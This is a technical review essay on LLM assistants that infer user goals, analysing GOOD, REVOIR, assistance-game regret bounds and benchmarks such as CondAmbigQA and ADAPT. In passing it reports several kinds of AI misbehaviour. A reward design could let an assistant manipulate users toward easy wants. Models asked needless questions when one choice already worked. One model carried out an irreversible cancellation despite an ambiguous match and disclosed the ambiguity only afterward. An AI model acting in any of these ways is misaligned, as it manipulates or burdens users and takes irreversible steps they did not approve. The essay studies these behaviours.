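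The reward has two odd consequences. It counts all goals equally, so an assistant that gets the flavour, the size and the brand right but buys dairy for an allergic customer earns three points out of four. And if the conversation can change what the user wants, an assistant can earn more by talking the user into wanting things that are easy to find. (GOOD never calculates an expected reward, so it has no such incentive built in.)

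The definition also covers both discovering goals the user already had and noticing when the user's goals change. A shopper who can't eat dairy had that restriction before anyone asked, so only the assistant's list of goals changes. The simulated users in the experiments have fixed written profiles, so the results are about discovering goals and provide little evidence about keeping up with a user who changes their mind.

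### From conversation to action

GOOD stands for "goals from open-ended dialogue". Each of its hypotheses is a list of up to eight goals that could together describe what the user wants. A round goes like this:

1. A language model picks a topic and asks an open question about it, and the user replies.
2. The model reads the conversation and the existing lists, and proposes a few new ones, some vague and some specific.
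3. It removes lists that are irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive. A placeholder called "Baseline" always stays and stands for anything not listed.
4. Code draws 30 per cent of the possible pairs of lists. For each pair, the model answers which list better represents what the user wants, or that both are equally likely or equally unlikely.
5. Code keeps score. A clear verdict adds 2 win points to one list and 2 loss points to the other. A tie adds 1 win point to both lists or 1 loss point to both.
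6. A planner, which is also a language model, receives the conversation and the lists with their scores. It chooses the next actions, which can include asking more questions or asking the user to confirm the result.

Between steps 5 and 6, the code turns each list's points into a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Here the number is the list's "true" win rate. With $w$ win points and $l$ loss points,

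$$\text{mean} = \frac{w+1}{w+l+2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{(w+1)(l+1)}{(w+l+2)^2\,(w+l+3)}$$

A list counts as certain if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. A list with no losses needs three wins, which give a mean of 0.875, because two wins give only 0.83. A list with one loss needs eight wins. The variance test never matters at these settings, because any list with a mean of at least 0.85 has a variance below 0.017.

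The explicit layer does less here than in the earlier systems. It sorts the lists into certain and uncertain, but it doesn't compare the value of asking a question with the value of acting. The planner uses the scores to decide whether to ask or act.

### Is a win rate a posterior probability?

A mean of 0.875 is not a posterior probability. Suppose three mutually exclusive hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When comparing two of them, a judge might pick each in proportion to its probability, choosing the first over the second two times out of three, or it might always pick the more likely one.

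| Posterior probability | Win rate, proportional judge | Win rate, judge who always picks the likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The probabilities add up to 1, but the win rates add up to 1.5, and with ten hypotheses they would add up to 5. GOOD's judge is probably closer to the last column, since Ma and colleagues set the model to give its most probable answer wherever they could. With that setting, a list that is slightly more plausible than its rivals wins as consistently as one that is far more plausible.

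Statisticians have long studied how to recover probabilities from pairwise comparisons. Hastie and Tibshirani, in *Classification by Pairwise Coupling*, used a model similar to Bradley–Terry. Wu, Lin and Weng (2004), in *Probability Estimates for Multi-class Classification by Pairwise Coupling*, proposed two further methods and found them more stable than counting votes. GOOD roughly counts votes, but it can't use these methods directly because they start from a probability for each comparison and GOOD records only a verdict. *Pairwise coupling of convolutional neural networks for better explicability of classification systems* (2019) notes that many methods recover the right distribution from consistent comparisons, so meeting that requirement doesn't determine how a method should handle inconsistent ones.

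The spread of the Beta distribution is also misleading, because it treats each comparison as independent evidence. If GOOD sampled 60 per cent of the pairs instead of 30, the distributions would get narrower even though the user had said nothing new.

The lists also don't exclude each other. Everyone who wants vanilla cake ingredients for 12 also wants cake ingredients, so the vaguer list must be at least as probable. But a language model asked which list is more "representative" of the user may well choose the detailed one. A list also becomes certain after five ties in which the model rates both lists as likely, so several incompatible lists can be certain at the same time.

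The scores therefore work as a ranking, but they can't replace the probabilities in a value-of-information calculation. A peanut allergy with a win rate of 0.2 might have a probability of 0.1, as in the table, or much less if the alternatives it was compared with are also unlikely.

### The 2024 version had a likelihood

GOOD originally did apply Bayes' rule. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, describe the earlier version, which they first presented at a workshop in 2024. For each goal $g$ on the list, they told a language model to role-play as a person who wants $g$, and read off the probability it gave to the words $u$ that the user had actually said:

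$$P(g \mid u) \;\propto\; P_{\text{LM}}(u \mid \text{role-play a person who wants } g)\;P(g)$$

Someone who wants cocoa is more likely to say "I'd like something sweet" than someone who wants noodles. This is similar to how CLIPS scores a sentence, except that here the words depend directly on the goal rather than on a plan for reaching it.

The early version also checked for missing goals. It added a hypothesis called the "Unspecified Goal", which prompted the language model to role-play a human without saying what the human wanted. If this hypothesis explained the user's words best, the system proposed new goals. For example, if the list contains only cocoa and noodles and the user says "I'd like something refreshing", a person with no stated goal is more likely to say this than a person who wants either item. Ordinary Bayesian updating lacks this check because it only compares the listed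 hypotheses with each other. The check doesn't detect a missing goal, though, if a wrong goal on the list explains the words well. Someone who wants pizza could naturally say "No satay tonight", so an assistant with pizza on its list might never infer the allergy.

Ma and colleagues tested the scoring on multiple-choice questions with five options, each paraphrased four times. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 94.4 per cent right, and the 70-billion version 88.3 per cent. Adding the Unspecified Goal lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. But the test was easy, because the code used the text of the correct option as the "user's words" and checked whether they were most probable when the goal was a paraphrase of that same option. A model can pass by recognising paraphrases, without knowing the answer or inferring anything about a person.

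The likelihood made the list of goals more useful in full shopping and household tasks, where the early version clearly beat one that kept the list but just asked a language model which goal was most likely. However, keeping a list was not yet worthwhile, because human raters saw no significant advantage over an assistant that planned directly from the conversation without one.

The later version replaced the likelihood with pairwise judgements. Scoring by role-play requires the probability of words that the model didn't write, which Ma and colleagues could get only from open models such as Llama. A pairwise judgement is a single written number, so any chatbot can supply it. But as a result of the change, GOOD's scores no longer have a clear meaning as probabilities.

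### Shopping, household and coding tests

In the main experiments with the later version, GPT-4o-mini simulated the users, GPT-4.1-mini or the reasoning model o4-mini ran the assistant, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the results. Ten of the users were shoppers with profiles, such as Zoe, a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and loves lemon drizzle cake. Four more wanted help from a robot in a simulated home, two with breakfast and two with arranging a desk.

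The baseline assistant planned from the whole conversation without a list of goals. Ma and colleagues also tried GOOD without the pairwise comparisons, asking the language model directly for the likeliest list. People recruited online graded some of the GPT-4.1-mini runs using the same instructions as the model. The table gives average scores in per cent:

| Assistant | Shopping, people | Shopping, model | Household, people | Household, model |
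|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no goals | 65.1 | 76.2 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| GOOD, pairwise comparisons | 74.8 | 81.6 | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| GOOD, direct question | 76.8 | 83.8 | 61.9 | 48.1 |

People rated both versions of GOOD about 10 points above the baseline in shopping and 18 to 20 points above it in the household. This is better evidence for an explicit list than the early version produced. It doesn't support the pairwise calculation in particular, because people rated the two versions almost equally. Their ratings of the two differed by less than 2 points in the household, while the language model's differed by 28.

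Ma and colleagues report correlations between human and model ratings of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the household. These match the correlations between the averages in the table, so each is based on only three pairs of numbers. Three pairs that rise together usually give a high correlation, even when the gaps differ in size as much as they do here. When people and the model rated the conversations instead of the results, they agreed that the baseline was worst but disagreed in both settings about which version of GOOD was better.

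GOOD leads in the household partly because the baseline often repeated questions or useless actions until it got stuck, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the growing length of the conversation. With o4-mini the baseline's household score, as graded by the model, rose from 32 to 45 per cent, but GOOD with comparisons still reached 69. GOOD was slower, taking 14 to 19 minutes per household run with pairwise comparisons and up to 54 with the direct question, compared with about 4 for the baseline.

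The revised paper uses newer small models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and adds two kinds of programming task. In the first, five of the ten users want the same function, which finds the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number. One has no further wishes, and the others want very descriptive names, a comment on every line, as few lines as possible, or unit tests. This is a good design for studying preferences because only the person changes. The other five users want different functions and have detailed specifications in their profiles, so the assistant mainly has to extract the details. In the second kind of task, the assistant has to repair existing software after a vague complaint, such as "Sometimes the custom ids I pass to nested inputs get ignored". GOOD usually needed more rounds than the baselines in these tests, and so more time and money.

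Language models also applied the scoring rules in the revision, and some of those rules are strange. Zoe's basket gets 40 per cent of its score from essential ingredients, 30 per cent from avoiding forbidden ones, and the rest from extras. One forbidden item lowers the avoidance score from 10 to 3. Zoe is allergic to almonds, but a basket that is perfect except for a bag of them scores 7.9, which rounds to 8 out of 10. In the dinner example, the penalty for the same mistake was 20 times the reward for a good meal. A system can get a high average under the basket rule and still buy things that could harm the user.

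The revision also adds two interpretability scores, one for whether a reader can trace each action to the assistant's goals and one for whether the conversation justifies each change to the goal list. Under the judge's instructions for the first score, the absence of explicit goal reasoning is "itself a failure of interpretability", and the instructions for the second also penalize systems that show none. The baselines have no goal list to show, so they score lower by design. The scores can help compare two versions of GOOD, but they can't show that GOOD is easier to understand than an assistant that explains itself in some other way. They also don't establish that the list caused the action, since the planner reads the whole conversation as well.

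### When the right answer is not on the list

In the revision's smallest and most informative experiment, Ma and colleagues tested GOOD's ranking by itself on 30 multiple-choice science questions. When the correct answer was among the candidates, GOOD ranked it first every time. When a language model had to generate the candidates, GOOD got 10 of the 30 questions right (33.3 per cent).

The chance of ending up with the right answer is the chance that it gets onto the list, multiplied by the chance that it then comes out on top:

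$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\theta \in \text{list}) \times P(\text{ranked first} \mid \theta \in \text{list})$$

If the second factor is 1, as it was with the given options, the first must be about one third. But the generated candidates may have been harder to tell apart than the original options, in which case some of the errors were ranking errors. With so few questions, the true figure for generated candidates could be from about 20 to 50 per cent. Even so, the drop is too large to be chance, and a better ranking method could do little to reduce it.

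The problem of support is that comparing candidates can't reveal that the right one is missing, because some candidate still wins. Suppose the assistant's lists for dinner are "satay", "pad thai" and "something quick with peanuts", and the user has an allergy that no list mentions. One of the three can still win all its comparisons over a few rounds, leaving the assistant certain of it and with no reason to defer. The Baseline placeholder and the "equally unlikely" verdict can prevent this, but only if the language model detects that something is wrong with every list.

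A growing list of goals still needs a good prior. As in BED-LLM, the prior moves into the proposal step, where a goal's chance of being considered depends on how likely the language model is to generate it. This distribution is hard to check because nobody writes it down.

Science questions are a rough stand-in for preferences. They have one right answer for everybody, and a model may know it from its training text. Inferring preferences is harder in one way, because general knowledge cannot settle whether Zoe eats nuts. It is easier in other ways, because a mostly right shopping list is still useful, while a mostly right science answer usually isn't, and a shopper can look into the basket and object. Some multiple-choice questions also make little sense without their options. The 33.3 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often assistants overlook what people want. A direct test would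 record real users' goals beforehand and count how often each goal appears on the assistant's list before the user mentions it.

### What can be proved when the preferences are listed

The learning rules of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, published in July 2026, show how much structure a guarantee requires. The set of possible preferences is finite and fixed. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees that round's preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the reward. The measure of failure is

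$$R_T = \Big(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\Big)\max_{\pi_H^*,\,\pi_A^*}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^*,\pi_A^*;\theta^{(t)}\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big)$$

This regret is how far the human and the assistant fall short of 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that it grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the human and the assistant agree in advance on a code for announcing new policies, the rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$. The computing time grows polynomially with the number of preferences and actions.

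The figure of 63 per cent comes from a problem called maximum coverage. For example, suppose a user can press one of three buttons, each of which brings a fixed dish. The user and the assistant do best by choosing the three dishes that together satisfy the most of the user's possible cravings. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee more than a fraction $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the best choice, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that this limit also applies to assistance games.

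In this theory, only the human's learning rule needs the list of preferences. The assistant needs to know its own possible actions and see the rewards, so it has no list of possible intents that could be incomplete. But it has to learn what each of the human's signals means by trial and error, and serving peanuts to an allergic user counts as one round with a low reward. GOOD's language model can interpret "no nuts, please" from the start, but GOOD has only one shopping trip and receives no rewards to learn from during it.

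The guarantee allows preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the human and assistant do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if preferences can respond in this way, regret can grow in proportion to $T$. Their example has one more preference than the human has signals, and the assistant earns a point only for naming the right preference. With three preferences and two signals, the best fixed pair of policies succeeds in at least two thirds of the rounds by ignoring the rarest preference. But an adversary who knows how the players choose their policies can always pick a preference that the players will get right at most half the time. The players then lose at least one sixth of a point per round compared with the best pair, however many rounds they play. With five preferences and four signals, they score at most 62.5 per cent of what the best pair scores,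 so even the 63 per cent guarantee fails.

In an open-universe game, what the user wants next can depend on what the assistant has just said or done, and the guarantee excludes that dependence. Real users' goals probably change more predictably than an adversary's would, for instance from "cake" to "vanilla cake for 12". A guarantee for real users would need a model of how conversation changes what people want, which GOOD leaves to the language model that proposes the next lists.

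## REVOIR: choosing between asking, acting and being corrected

In GOOD, a language model is given the scores and chooses between asking and acting. REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, instead estimates the expected reward of asking a question first and of acting now, then takes the option with the higher estimate. The calculation also accounts for what users often reveal about their preferences when they object to a bad result, a source of information that most work on clarifying questions ignores.

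### A game made of messages

REVOIR's game has the usual parts of an assistance game, with the state split into the outside world and the conversation so far. The user opens with a request, and the two sides then take turns. A message can be a request, a question, an answer, a correction or a goodbye. It can also be an action in itself, as when the assistant answers a factual question. The shared reward is

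$$R = G(s, \theta) - C(a^{\text{user}}, a^{\text{agent}})$$

$G$ measures how well the final state serves the user's intent, and the players receive it once, when the conversation ends. $C$ is the burden on the user of reading and writing, counted for each message. Because $G$ can take any value on a scale, an assistant may earn most of the reward without determining the intent exactly.

The game has two versions, which differ in who ends it. Under agent termination, the assistant's first action ends the game. Under user termination, the user looks at the result and either accepts it, which ends the game, or sends a correction and lets the assistant try again.

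Like most practical systems, REVOIR assumes a fixed user model, which turns the game into a POMDP. Existing POMDP solvers can't handle open-ended language, so REVOIR plans only one step ahead.

### Five interpretations and a score out of ten

One question from the tests is "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" Edmund Gwenn did in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough did in the 1994 remake, and there are television versions. REVOIR's language model lists up to five things the user might mean. The prompt requires every interpretation to have a different answer and instructs the model to merge any two that the same answer would satisfy. The list therefore leaves out differences that can't affect the reply.

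Given a second prompt, the language model scores each interpretation from 0 to 10 for consistency with what the user has said. A 10 means all the user's replies fit the interpretation, a 5 means they are neutral, and a 0 means at least one contradicts it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use these verbal scores because text probabilities change with typos and length.

The paper describes the score as a "semantic" log-likelihood, but in the question-answering tests the code divides each score by the total, as if the scores were likelihoods. This choice can determine whether the assistant is very unsure or nearly certain. Suppose one interpretation scores 10 and four others score 5 each. The code gives the first a weight of 0.33. If it had treated the scores as logarithms and exponentiated them before dividing, the weight would have been 0.97.

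As in BED-LLM, the prior enters only through the list, and an intent on it gets no extra weight for being common.

### What asking and acting are worth

The assistant can't observe the true reward, so it uses a proxy. A language model scores how well a draft reply would serve each interpretation from 0 to 10, and the code averages the scores using the weights. In the question-answering tests, the proxy has no reference answer to check facts against. If the model has learned incorrectly that another actor played Santa in 1994, it may write that actor's name in a draft and then score the draft 10.

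Call the average, minus any cost of the reply, $R^{\text{act}}(s,b)$, where $b$ is the current set of weighted interpretations. With $s'$ and $b'$ for the state and belief after the user's next message, the two values are

$$V^{\text{act}} = R^{\text{act}}(s,b) + \mathbb{E}\big[R^{\text{act}}(s',b') - C(\text{correction})\big]$$

$$V^{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{act}}(s',b')\big] - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{answer})$$

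The second term of $V^{\text{act}}$ applies only if the user can correct the assistant, and it is zero when the user accepts the first attempt. REVOIR asks the user a question if $V^{\text{ask}}$ is greater than $V^{\text{act}}$, and otherwise acts. To estimate $V^{\text{ask}}$, it generates five questions and simulates how a user with each interpretation would answer them. For each simulated answer, it updates its belief and generates a new reply.

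Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for $\mathbb{E}[V^{\text{act}}(s',b')]$, the whole expected value after the answer. The term usually means only the gain over acting now, as in Dong and colleagues' definition, so one has to subtract the current $V^{\text{act}}$ from the first quantity to compare the two.

In this invented example, the 1947 film has a weight of 0.6, and the remakes share the remaining 0.4. The right name is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. A question and its answer together reduce the value to the user by 0.1, and so does a correction. Either one reveals which version the user means.

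| | The reply is final | The user can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply "Edmund Gwenn" now | 0.60 | 0.60 + 0.40 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.96 |
| Ask which version first | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Better choice | Ask | Reply |

The question would improve the final reply by 0.4, well above the burden it places on the user. When the user can correct the reply, the improvement shrinks to 0.04. Every user has to answer a question, but only the 40 per cent who meant another version need to make a correction.

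REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight, whatever the reply. In this example that gives 0.4, which happens to be exactly right. But suppose the assistant drafts a reply that lists every version with its actor, and the proxy scores it 0.9 under every interpretation. Nobody would need to correct this reply, yet REVOIR still puts the chance of a correction at 0.4 and adds 0.36 for the second attempt. The total is 1.26, though no outcome is worth more than 1. This error favours acting over asking.

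Free information never lowers the expected reward of someone who uses it well, a classical result that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate for REVOIR. The result requires the assistant to choose from the same set of actions before and after the user answers its question. But in the question-answering tests, REVOIR writes only one reply per belief, so the reply it writes before the user answers can happen to be better than the one it writes afterward.

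They therefore prove a weaker version. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each draft comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reply with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. With $K$ drafts, asking is sure to help on average if it raises the best possible reward by more than

$$\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^K$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.2$, this threshold is 0.24 with one draft and 0.05 with five. Both results also assume that the assistant updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but using scores out of ten does not guarantee this.

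### Results on ambiguous questions

*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs ambiguous questions with "conditions", the unstated assumptions under which each possible answer is correct. REVOIR's tests use a 2,000-question version, with 200 questions reserved for the final test. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini plays the user, and its prompt gives one of the conditions as the true intent. It also grades the final answer from 0 to 1. The assistant may ask up to ten questions, and under user termination it may receive up to five corrections.

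The user's burden depends on the length of each message. The budget is 100 words for an assistant message and 50 for a user message. The burden is zero within the budget, then rises linearly to 1 at twice the budget. Interrupting the user with a short question therefore adds no burden.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several alternatives:

- *ReAct*, a standard way of running language-model agents, in which the model writes a line of reasoning and then chooses to ask or answer. A stronger version samples several such steps, takes a majority vote on whether to ask, and picks the best sample from the winning side.
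- *REIGN*, which is REVOIR with certainty about the intent as its reward. This makes it maximize information gain, less the cost of messages.
- *Entropy thresholding*, which keeps the same beliefs as REVOIR but asks until its uncertainty falls below a fixed level.
- A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions.

With GPT-5.4-mini and a final answer, REIGN and entropy thresholding were nearly as correct as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. REVOIR was more correct than every version of ReAct with both this model and Llama-3.1-70B. Dong and colleagues had already tested a similar rule for final actions, which matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

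The fullest figures are for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The word budgets in brackets are for the assistant and the user:

| Method | Questions, final answer | Correctness | Questions, correctable answer | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR (100, 50) | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR (300, 150) | 5.2 | 0.550 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.569 |
| REIGN (100, 50) | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.560 |
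| REIGN (300, 150) | 8.2 | 0.529 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.556 |
| Entropy thresholding | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| ReAct, best of 20 | 5.6 | 0.564 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 0.552 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 3.3 | 0.451 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.493 |
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct, shown the true answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0 | 0.619 |

On this model, REVOIR saves the user effort more than it improves answers, since plain ReAct is about as correct but asks more questions. REVOIR also needs more computation than plain ReAct, using 11,000 to 22,000 tokens (pieces of text read or written) per conversation compared with 2,600. Sampling ReAct 20 times takes 74,000.

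The clearest evidence that the calculation works comes from comparing the two versions of the game. When the user can correct the answer, REVOIR asks about half as many questions, and the total of questions and corrections falls at six of the seven word budgets tested (at the smallest, it rises from 1.9 to 2.2). The total rises for every other method that interacts with the user. For entropy thresholding, it rises from 4 to 12 because the stopping rule doesn't account for the burden a correction places on the user or the information it would reveal.

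### More reasoning, fewer questions

An obvious alternative to REVOIR is to have a model reason longer before it decides whether to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it rarely asked for clarification, and its correctness improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers infer that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether the question was clear.

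With some reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered at once and beat all the interactive methods, because its answers covered several interpretations. For the Santa question, it listed the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television versions. The grading favors this strategy more than someone listening to a voice assistant would, because it doesn't penalize length. The strategy is still reasonable, since there is no need to identify the user's intent if one reply serves every likely intent.

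Newer and larger models can err in the other direction. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks such as choosing an apartment for a group when one preference is unknown. In half the tasks, one choice was acceptable whatever the missing information was, so the model should have acted. These tasks accounted for 303 of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude's 551. GPT-6 Astra still made the right decision 93 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent when the prompt specified the response format and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best choice in each possible case. Asking for this evidence makes the model do part of a value-of-information calculation in words.

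The two studies' prompts and tasks differ too much to show a trend from asking too little to asking too much. But both suggest that a model's tendency to ask is a poor guide to whether an answer would change the decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly in 43 planning tasks, such as assigning vehicles to passengers. Some hidden facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but left it unchanged. Four frontier models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that changed the plan and 32 to 41 per cent of those that didn't.

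### Breakfast for sixteen invented people

The second test is harder because the intent is a whole set of preferences. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a text simulation of a house in which an assistant prepares breakfast for one of 16 invented people. Each person has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. Short programs check the finished breakfast, and the score is the share of preferences it satisfies. An unfinished dish counts as violating every preference about it.

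Patel and colleagues also trained an assistant to ask questions, using a method they call Reflection-DPO. A "teacher" model given the preferences generates the next action, and the "student" model proposes a question that might have let it predict that action. They add the question to the training data if it makes the action more probable.

REVOIR needs no such training, but it plays a simplified version of the game. It asks all its questions first and then carries out a complete plan, while the other assistants can ask at any point. To value a question, a language model writes a plan for each imagined answer, predicts the resulting breakfast and judges it against the guessed preferences. All the systems run on Llama-3.1-70B:

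| Assistant | Seen people (%) | Unseen people (%) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1 | 36.8 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1 | 42.9 | 9.5–9.8 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1 | 50.8 | 22 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles | 35.0 | 33.0 | 2.0–2.3 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 51.5 | 49.5 | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, with examples | 49.5 | 50.2 | 2.4 |
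| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8 | 56.0 | 2.0–2.1 |

The best version beats Reflection-DPO by 13 to 15 points with about a fifth of the questions. Without examples, REVOIR still matches the assistant that asks before every action, which uses 11 times as many questions. (Many of those are wasted on things like whether the stove is set to medium heat.)

But the ask-or-act rule explains only part of this result. Both versions of REVOIR use the same rule. The "whole profiles" version keeps six hypotheses, each a complete list of preferences. The "separate preferences" version lists 16 possible preferences and tracks the probability of each on its own. Without examples, the first does no better than ReAct, and the second scores about 16 points higher.

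REVOIR probably uses separate yes-or-no guesses because they can represent more combinations of preferences. Six profiles can represent only six combinations, while 16 separate guesses can represent 65,536. The drawback is that separate guesses don't capture how preferences are related. If REVOIR learns that someone avoids dairy, updating that guess does not by itself lower the probability that they want cream in their coffee, so the language model has to account for the connection when it scores each preference.

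Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not run the information-gain version on ADAPT, or a version that has separate preferences and always asks two questions. The test therefore supports REVOIR as a whole but gives little evidence that its way of choosing when to ask is better than a simpler one.

As examples, REVOIR's prompt includes the full preference lists of 12 of the 16 people. The prompt therefore already contains the correct list for each "seen" person, so the 56.0 per cent for unseen people is the fairer figure. It is still 6.5 points above the result without examples. In assistance-game terms, the examples are a sample from the true prior, because the same researchers wrote all 16 people's preferences. A company could supply similar examples from its records of real customers, but an assistant with no previous users would have no such records.

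### How far one step of lookahead goes

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name REVOIR's shortsightedness as a limit: it can miss a question that only prepares the way for the next one.

The ADAPT results may show the effect of this shortsightedness. The penalty for each question is only 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an ideal assistant would keep asking until no answer could noticeably improve breakfast. REVOIR stops after about two questions and scores nearly 10 points below the assistant that knows the preferences. Noisy estimates could also explain this, since REVOIR tries out each question on only four sampled combinations of preferences. The missing preferences may also not be among the 16 it listed.

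Asking everything at the start can also waste questions. At that point the assistant knows the rooms and furniture but has not yet opened the cupboards, so it may ask about oat milk in a house that has none. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that theories of the value of information all predict that the timing of a question should matter, and that recovering from badly timed interruptions takes additional effort. REVOIR's cost functions count words or questions but do not account for when they arrive.

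### One model in every role

In each experiment, a single language model fills all of REVOIR's internal roles, so a gap in the model's knowledge can affect all of them. If the model has no information about the 1973 television version of the film, none of the roles will identify a reason to ask about it.

On ADAPT, Llama-3.1-70B runs the assistant and also plays the user. REVOIR predicts the user's answers with a prompt that is nearly word for word the one that produces the real answers, but with guessed preferences in place of the true ones. REVOIR's model of the user is therefore almost correct by construction. The question-answering tests are more demanding because GPT-4o mini plays the user and a different model runs the assistant.

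Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with an inattentive user. In one exchange out of five, the simulated user ignored the question and replied with something like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's user model did not account for such replies. When the answer was final, REVOIR still had the highest correctness on both Llama models. When the user could correct it, REVOIR on the smaller model came within 0.004 of REIGN's correctness while asking about half as many questions, and on the larger model it had the highest correctness and needed the least help. The researchers also raised the share of inattentive replies to as much as 90 per cent on the smaller model. ReAct's correctness visibly declined, while REVOIR's and REIGN's held up.

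Dismissive replies are a mild form of misspecification. They contain no information, so they fit every interpretation about equally well and leave the weights where they were. The test doesn't include users who misremember or answer a slightly different question, whose replies would push the weights towards the wrong intent.

### Corrections that come too late or say too little

No person has yet used REVOIR, but nine people recruited at a university read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 answers, including 64 of the 71 it had accepted but only 8 of the 18 it had rejected. Several of the other 10 rejected answers did conflict with what the user was supposed to have meant, but the readers accepted them. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulated user does, sometimes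 because they don't notice the mistake.

A correction can also leave out the fact the assistant needs. Tang and colleagues had 19 people answer a planning assistant's questions and accept or reject its plans. When a plan was wrong, 43 per cent of the participants' replies omitted the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7 per cent of an ordinary simulated user's replies.

In the Santa example, suppose that a correction that omits the fact ("no, not that one") leaves the assistant with no reward, while answers to questions stay reliable. Replying at once is worth 0.93 at the simulator's omission rate and 0.79 at the human rate. Asking first is worth 0.90, so an assistant that relied on the simulator would reply at once when it should ask a human user first. The two options are worth the same at an omission rate of 15 per cent.

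This calculation understates how much real corrections help, since even a bare rejection gives the assistant some information and people can object again. Tang and colleagues found that, with human operators, 33 per cent of the assistant's first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 8 per cent of its last ones.

Some mistakes have effects that remain even after a perfect correction. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that a misunderstanding that a chatbot's user could simply correct becomes a lasting change to the world once the assistant has tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of each action and puts actions with no practical remedy in a separate class.

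Suppose a user with two hotel bookings says "cancel my booking", and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to one of them being the one the user means. The penalties are as before, but cancelling the wrong booking also loses $L$, because someone else takes the room. Acting at once is worth $0.96 - 0.4L$, so the assistant should ask first if $L$ is more than 0.15.

REVOIR's equations can represent this. After a correction, the assistant acts again from the state that its first action created, and the best reward still available there may be low. But none of the experiments tests this, because a wrong answer in the question-answering tests changes nothing in the world, and nobody can correct the assistant in the household tests. The cost functions also leave out any harm from a wrong action, so a designer would have to assign a number to the lost room, just as someone had to supply the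 −20 for the peanut dish.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that ordinary agents act more readily when an action can be undone. But in one version of its tests, Qwen3.5-27B sometimes carried out an irreversible cancellation even though a second record also matched the request. In 63 per cent of those runs, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation.

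## Can the language model do the Bayesian updating itself?

Most of the systems so far leave the updating to ordinary code, partly because earlier language models did it badly. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether this is still necessary. They study AI systems that do science, but the same question applies to an assistant that infers preferences. They measured whether a model's probabilities obey the basic rules of probability, how close its updates come to the exact ones, and how much its errors harm the choices based on those updates.

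### Probabilities that lose money

Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, gave a probability of 0.6 that a Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election. In a separate conversation, it gave a probability of 0.5 that someone who is not a Democrat will win. If a bet on each outcome pays $1 when it wins, these probabilities correspond to prices of $0.60 and $0.50. Someone who buys both bets spends $1.10, and exactly one bet pays, so they lose $0.10 whoever wins the election.

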